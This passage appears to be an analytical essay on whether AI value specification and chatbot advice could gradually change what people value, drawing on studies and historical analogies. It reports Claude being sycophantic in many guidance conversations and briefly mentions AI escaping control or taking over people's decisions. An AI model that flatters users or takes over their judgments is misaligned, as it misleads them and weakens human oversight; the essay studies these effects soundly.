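In Rahman's study, chatbots from three companies moved people in the same direction, as one would expect if their answers were similar in some relevant way. But participants asked their own questions, and their advice did not become more alike. By the third questionnaire, people in the chat groups varied less than those in the reading group in how strongly they put some values above others, partly because the reading group had become more varied. The chat groups did not converge on the same values. People can therefore move in the same direction and remain as different from each other as they were.

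Groups that mix people and AI may also preserve diversity better than groups of AI systems alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a story-revision experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that nobody has established how common delegation is, since most studies ask people about their intentions or their use of AI rather than observing their decisions. They also point out that AI advice can introduce people to options they would never have considered. A feedback loop between AI and its users' values would matter most for alignment if many users took their values from a few similar models and developers then treated those users' judgments as independent evidence of what people want.

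### How often users hand over value judgments

Most conversations with chatbots aren't about what to value. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations in WildChat and classed only 92 as requests for advice, of which 23 involved a conflict between values. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a higher figure: in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations, users asked what they should do in their personal life. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the WildChat count missed requests made after the first message and its users were talking to older models.

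In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for users who left moral judgments to the AI. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
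| Moderate | Regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Together, the three levels make up about 2% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases make up about one in 190, so a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than half a million such cases a day if its users behaved similarly. These counts are approximate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would meet it whenever the human's rating wasn't severe.

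In the moderate and severe cases, users most often asked Claude to judge someone in their lives, for example whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Claude answered, sometimes calling the partner "toxic" or saying that the user should leave. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely argued with them. Asking doesn't show that anyone's values changed. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulating her may be certain that manipulation is wrong and still not know his motives.

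Sharma and colleagues also searched the 1.5 million conversations for signs that users had made judgments at odds with their own values, and found none. But they could detect this only if a user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who had fully adopted the model's values.

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. According to Anthropic, Claude was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering, in 25% of conversations that sought guidance on relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy would tend to strengthen a user's existing views, whereas passing on a developer's values would tend to replace them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that sycophancy could also hide from users how far an assistant's values differ from their own. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems,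 with another copy of Claude grading the answers against its constitution. In difficult test conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, though other changes in training may have contributed. Written principles can therefore affect the relationship advice people receive. Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether the answers change anyone's mind.

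Training on users' approval could make models more willing to make value judgments for them. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations in which users handed over value judgments to a moderate or severe degree received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users later showed signs of having made a judgment that wasn't really their own. A company that trained on the ratings alone would reward models for making these judgments, because most users rate a conversation before they have had time to regret relying on the model.

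The researchers also tested a reward model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over a user's beliefs, judgments or decisions, and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers the reward model scored highest did not much change how often Claude took over. The reward model did little to encourage Claude to ask users what they themselves thought was right, though some users may sincerely want a verdict, and people often defer sensibly to a doctor or an older friend.

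## Whether the historical cases carry over to AI alignment

The experiments on chatbot users followed people for two weeks at most. Anyone who wants to know what decades of AI might do to people's values therefore has to argue from older records. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Simplified records of people, land and schools changed what people valued.
2. Value specification also produces simplified records.
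3. The conditions that made the earlier records powerful hold for AI as well.
4. Value specification will therefore change what people value.

The historical evidence supports only a milder version of the opening premise. Some forest inspectors seem to have come to love straight rows of trees, and many families probably grew attached to surnames that a clerk had invented. But most peasants, deans and doctors changed their behavior with no clear sign that their values had changed too.

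Value specification does simplify values, at least as researchers usually practise it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 90% treated values as measurable. They also found that 53% treated values as fixed, which would leave no room for specification to change them. That last figure is unreliable because reviewers reading the same paper agreed on this question only about half the time.

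That leaves the claim that AI meets the same conditions, which is the weakest part of the argument.

### Four kinds of record

| | Colonial Indian census | Law school ranking | Payment targets for UK doctors | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people scored see the score? | Caste leaders did; ordinary members may not have | Yes | Yes | No, and it scores answers, not people |
| Are stakes attached? | Mainly respect; in Punjab, caste also affected access to land | Applicants, jobs and money | At first, 20–25% of a practice's income | None for users; annotators may lose work if they ignore their guidelines |
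| Is it repeated? | Every ten years | Every year | Every year | For every answer during training, and again for later models |
| Does it have rivals? | Local custom | None with much influence | Medical training and clinical guidelines | Other companies' models, friends, books |
| What does it leave out? | Most of what caste meant locally | Each school's own aims | Care outside the hundred or so indicators | The reasons for each choice |
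| Can people contest it? | Yes, by petition | Yes; U.S. News changed its formula after a boycott | A single practice could not change the targets | Hardly; users can rate answers but cannot inspect the scores |

Law school rankings had nearly every feature that might make a record powerful: they were public, high-stakes, repeated yearly and without a serious rival. Even so, there was only weak evidence that deans came to value rank for its own sake. A reward model has fewer of these features, so it should affect people less unless it influences them in some other way.

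### Why a reward model is unlike a ranking

German foresters remade the woods to fit their tables. In RLHF, engineers change a language model to fit a record of human preferences, so the process can change people only through making the record or using the model. A dean could look up her school's rank every year and worry about it, but chatbot users can't see the score used to train the model. Value capture requires an explicit version of a value, which a hidden score does not provide.

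Annotators are also few. Only 29 of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100, although one project used 13,000. Companies may well employ more raters than academic projects. Still, a census covered the same people that officials then used it to govern, whereas a reward model is trained on the judgments of a small group and affects a much larger one. If people's values changed only through answering questions, AI would change the values of very few people.

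Developers can also train language models on prose, which preserves reasons that a ranking discards, but researchers can turn that prose back into numbers. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) starts from 66 values drawn from a constitution. For each value, a language model compares two answers and estimates the probabilities that a judge who held that value would prefer answer A, prefer answer B, or have no preference. These estimates give much more information than an annotator's single click, but they don't include the constitution's reasons for any of the values.

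Newer systems generally sort people more finely than a census did. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) gives the example of Netflix, which places each viewer in one of more than two thousand groups and can adjust the placement after every film. Finer categories can still be wrong. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) cites a 2019 survey of Facebook users about the interests the company had assigned to them for advertising. 13% found the categories very accurate and 46% somewhat accurate, while 27% felt misrepresented and 11% had no categories. Facebook had assigned Rinehart, who is white, an "African-American multicultural affinity". Users who never look at such a label are unlikely to change to fit it.

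Language models also leave things out, especially what is rare. *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains that training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations. The results are worse for small groups and for anything new, and the model may give no sign that its output is unreliable. A value that people are only beginning to form would almost by definition be rare in the training data, so a model might handle new values badly even if it handles long-established ones well.

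### Reach, updates and hidden standards

AI could also be more powerful than the older records, partly because it reaches so many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. About 1,000 people took part in the company's consultation on the Model Spec, or one for every 1.2 million users. At this scale, even a slight influence in one direction could matter, and researchers may struggle to find a comparison group of people who have never used a chatbot. But a large audience isn't evidence of a strong influence on each user. Most users want help with a task, and they ask different questions and get different answers.

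Developers also update their systems much more often than officials repeated a census. OpenAI plans its Model Spec only a few months ahead, whereas Indian censuses were ten years apart. Farrell and Shalizi describe the intervals between new frontier models as long, since training one is extremely expensive, but they are comparing these models with advertising systems that companies can retrain cheaply.

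Frequent updates could speed up a drift in values if each new model learned from people who had used the last one, as in the illustration of the doctor and her hospital's rating form. Frequent updates could also prevent drift. Surnames stayed the same for generations, long enough to become part of people's identities, but people have less time to become attached to a standard that changes every few months. Updates also let developers correct mistakes.

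Unlike a ranking, a language model can apply a standard to a person's own case. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that officials could use models as "ideological oracles" to work out what a general goal implies for situations that the people who set it never considered. They report that a senior official at the US Defense Department wants staff to have AI agents check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. A law school dean could not learn from her school's rank whom to admit, and she had to decide for herself how far to follow the ranking. Someone who can ask a model what the standard requires may do less of that thinking.

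The standard itself is often hard to see. Farrell and Fourcade illustrate this with American lending. Until the 1970s, lenders openly judged borrowers by traits such as race, gender and marital status. They also avoided poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining that anyone could see on a map. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual credit scores, which borrowers found harder to contest or organise against. Some lenders have since applied machine learning to signals as weak as a borrower's average phone battery level.

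Farrell and Fourcade draw on Hacking's work on how people respond to being classified, and add that people can respond consciously only if they know about the category. People therefore find a hidden standard harder to resist, but also harder to adopt as their own.

Which of these matters more depends on how the change would happen. A dean has to see a rank to chase it, but a user could gradually come to expect reassurance from everyone without ever seeing the specification. Rankings and paid targets are poor guides to changes people don't notice. Surnames are a better guide, because children who grew up with them had no reason to think about the record. Chatbots are too new to test whether the same will happen with them.

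The written principles are less hidden than the scores, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs. A user can find a principle and object to it, but cannot tell how much it influenced a particular answer.

### The people for whom the analogy is closest

Annotators most resemble the British doctors. They know the standard, apply it all day, and their pay may depend on following it. The doctors' experience suggests that many annotators would drop the standard when they left the job, particularly if they had firm views of their own about good answers. The people companies consult about principles have much less in common with anyone in the historical cases, because they usually take part once and lose nothing by disagreeing. Users are not scored and have no stake in a score, so the analogy fits them only loosely, in that they live with what a record has produced.

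The historical comparison fits best for people assessed by AI-run schools, employers and agencies. They have a lot to lose, may face the same kind of system many times, and can rarely change the criteria. In *High-Tech Modernism*, a reply to Farrell and Fourcade, Janeway (2023) points to gig workers, such as drivers and couriers, whose work is organised by algorithms.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 people on how people present themselves to an AI assessor. In one, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when the researchers mentioned no assessment, 5.60 when people expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. At least four days later, the researchers again assigned assessors at random. People who switched from an AI to a human assessor now described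 themselves as less analytical, and those who switched from a human to an AI described themselves as more analytical.

The descriptions varied with the assessor, so the change was in what participants expressed and did not outlast the incentive. It could still affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

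Participants assumed that the AI preferred analytical people; nobody had told them so. When the researchers had some participants write down why an algorithm might also be able to consider emotion and intuition, those participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people assessed by a human. Farrell and Fourcade's point about visibility therefore needs a qualification, because an applicant who knows that a system is judging her can adapt to it without knowing its criteria. A false rumour about what hiring systems reward might influence applicants as much as the truth. Goergen and colleagues did not study long-term effects, so it is unknown whether years of such applications would change what people value.

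This group is imperfect evidence for the argument from history, because the standard that puts pressure on an applicant is normally the employer's list of criteria, not the record of human preferences that a developer used to align the model. The cases that most resemble the historical ones therefore have the weakest connection with alignment. The connection is stronger if an employer simply asks a general-purpose chatbot to pick the best letters, because the model's learned standard for a good letter then becomes the criterion. If many employers did this with the same few models, applicants would face something like the single ranking that law schools faced.

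### How serious the effect would be

Farrell and Fourcade conclude that algorithmic systems have already "fundamentally transformed our moral intuitions" about authority, truth and who deserves what. They see algorithms as successors to state classification, but ones that also distribute opportunities, as markets do, and keep adjusting to people's reactions. Platforms present the results as simply what users want, which hides the company's own goals. The essay gives examples but doesn't measure anyone's values before and after, so their claim about moral intuitions is a hypothesis. Farrell's later essay with Shalizi is more cautious and treats the feedback between AI and society as an open subject.

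Others would shift attention from people's values to the institutions that decide what AI systems aim for. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) traces misalignment to three sources: objectives that are poor proxies, information that some people have and others lack, and conflict between people with an interest in the system. Predictive policing can involve all three. The software uses past arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests also depend on where police patrol. It therefore sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and the residents have little chance to correct the data. The new arrests reinforce the pattern in the record without changing anyone's values.

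LaCroix concludes that developers cannot solve alignment once and for all, and that institutions have to keep managing it through audits, incident reports, public consultation and ways for affected people to contest decisions. He expects this to become harder as systems become more general and reach more kinds of people. Edelman and colleagues similarly want to align AI systems together with the institutions that shape them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the people affected. Such a standard, like a code of conduct for doctors, would not have to change every time users' preferences did.

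An advantage of governance is that it does not require values to stay fixed. LaCroix wants systems that people can correct as their understanding of their own values changes. But people can contest a decision only if they notice that the system departs from what they care about. Bob the believer would not complain about his conspiracy theories. If an AI system had brought people's values into line with its own outputs, a regulator who relied on complaints would find nothing wrong.

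Farrell and Shalizi take a more favourable view of legibility, arguing that markets, bureaucracies and democracies all depend on simplified descriptions because nobody can keep track of millions of people individually. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let buyers trade grain without inspecting it. The grades also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense. Neither effect required farmers to change their minds about what good grain was. In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell notes that Scott, an anarchist, greatly preferred societies that valued local knowledge to the modern world. A reader who likes modern hospitals and pensions could accept all of Scott's history and still think the records did more good than harm.

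For AI, the case for legibility is that developers will train their models on somebody's values whether or not they consult widely. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed did not say whose values the AI should follow. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the model was aligned mostly to the preferences of its labellers and researchers. People whose values go unrecorded have little influence on the model, and being left out doesn't spare them from using it. This is a good reason to record more people's values, though it does not show that recording them is harmless.

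Finally, some researchers put the danger of misaligned AI first. Burns and colleagues (2023), whom Smart and colleagues quote, wrote, "No need to solve human values." They assumed that developers could make a superhuman AI researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe before settling hard philosophical questions about values. If an AI system could escape human control and kill large numbers of people, a gradual change in what users want from advice looks minor by comparison. Preventing such a disaster also doesn't require a subtle account of human values, since nearly everyone objects to being killed and will continue to.

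Farrell and Shalizi reject this ranking of dangers. They regard superintelligence as a myth from 1990s science fiction, and AI as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies. But an idea is not false because it came from science fiction, and a technology that reorganises society can also be dangerous in its own right.

The two dangers are also connected, because developers rely on human judgment to notice when a model behaves badly. A drift in people's values would do little to keep them from noticing an attempted killing, but it could keep them from noticing subtler failures, such as a model gradually taking over decisions people once wanted to make themselves. How much this drift matters depends partly on time. If a catastrophe is possible within a few years, a change that takes a generation, as attachment to surnames probably did, is less of a worry. But if developers avoid catastrophe,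 slow changes will have decades to build up. Smart and colleagues warn against waiting until then to address the question, because narrow ways of defining and recording values may already be standard practice.
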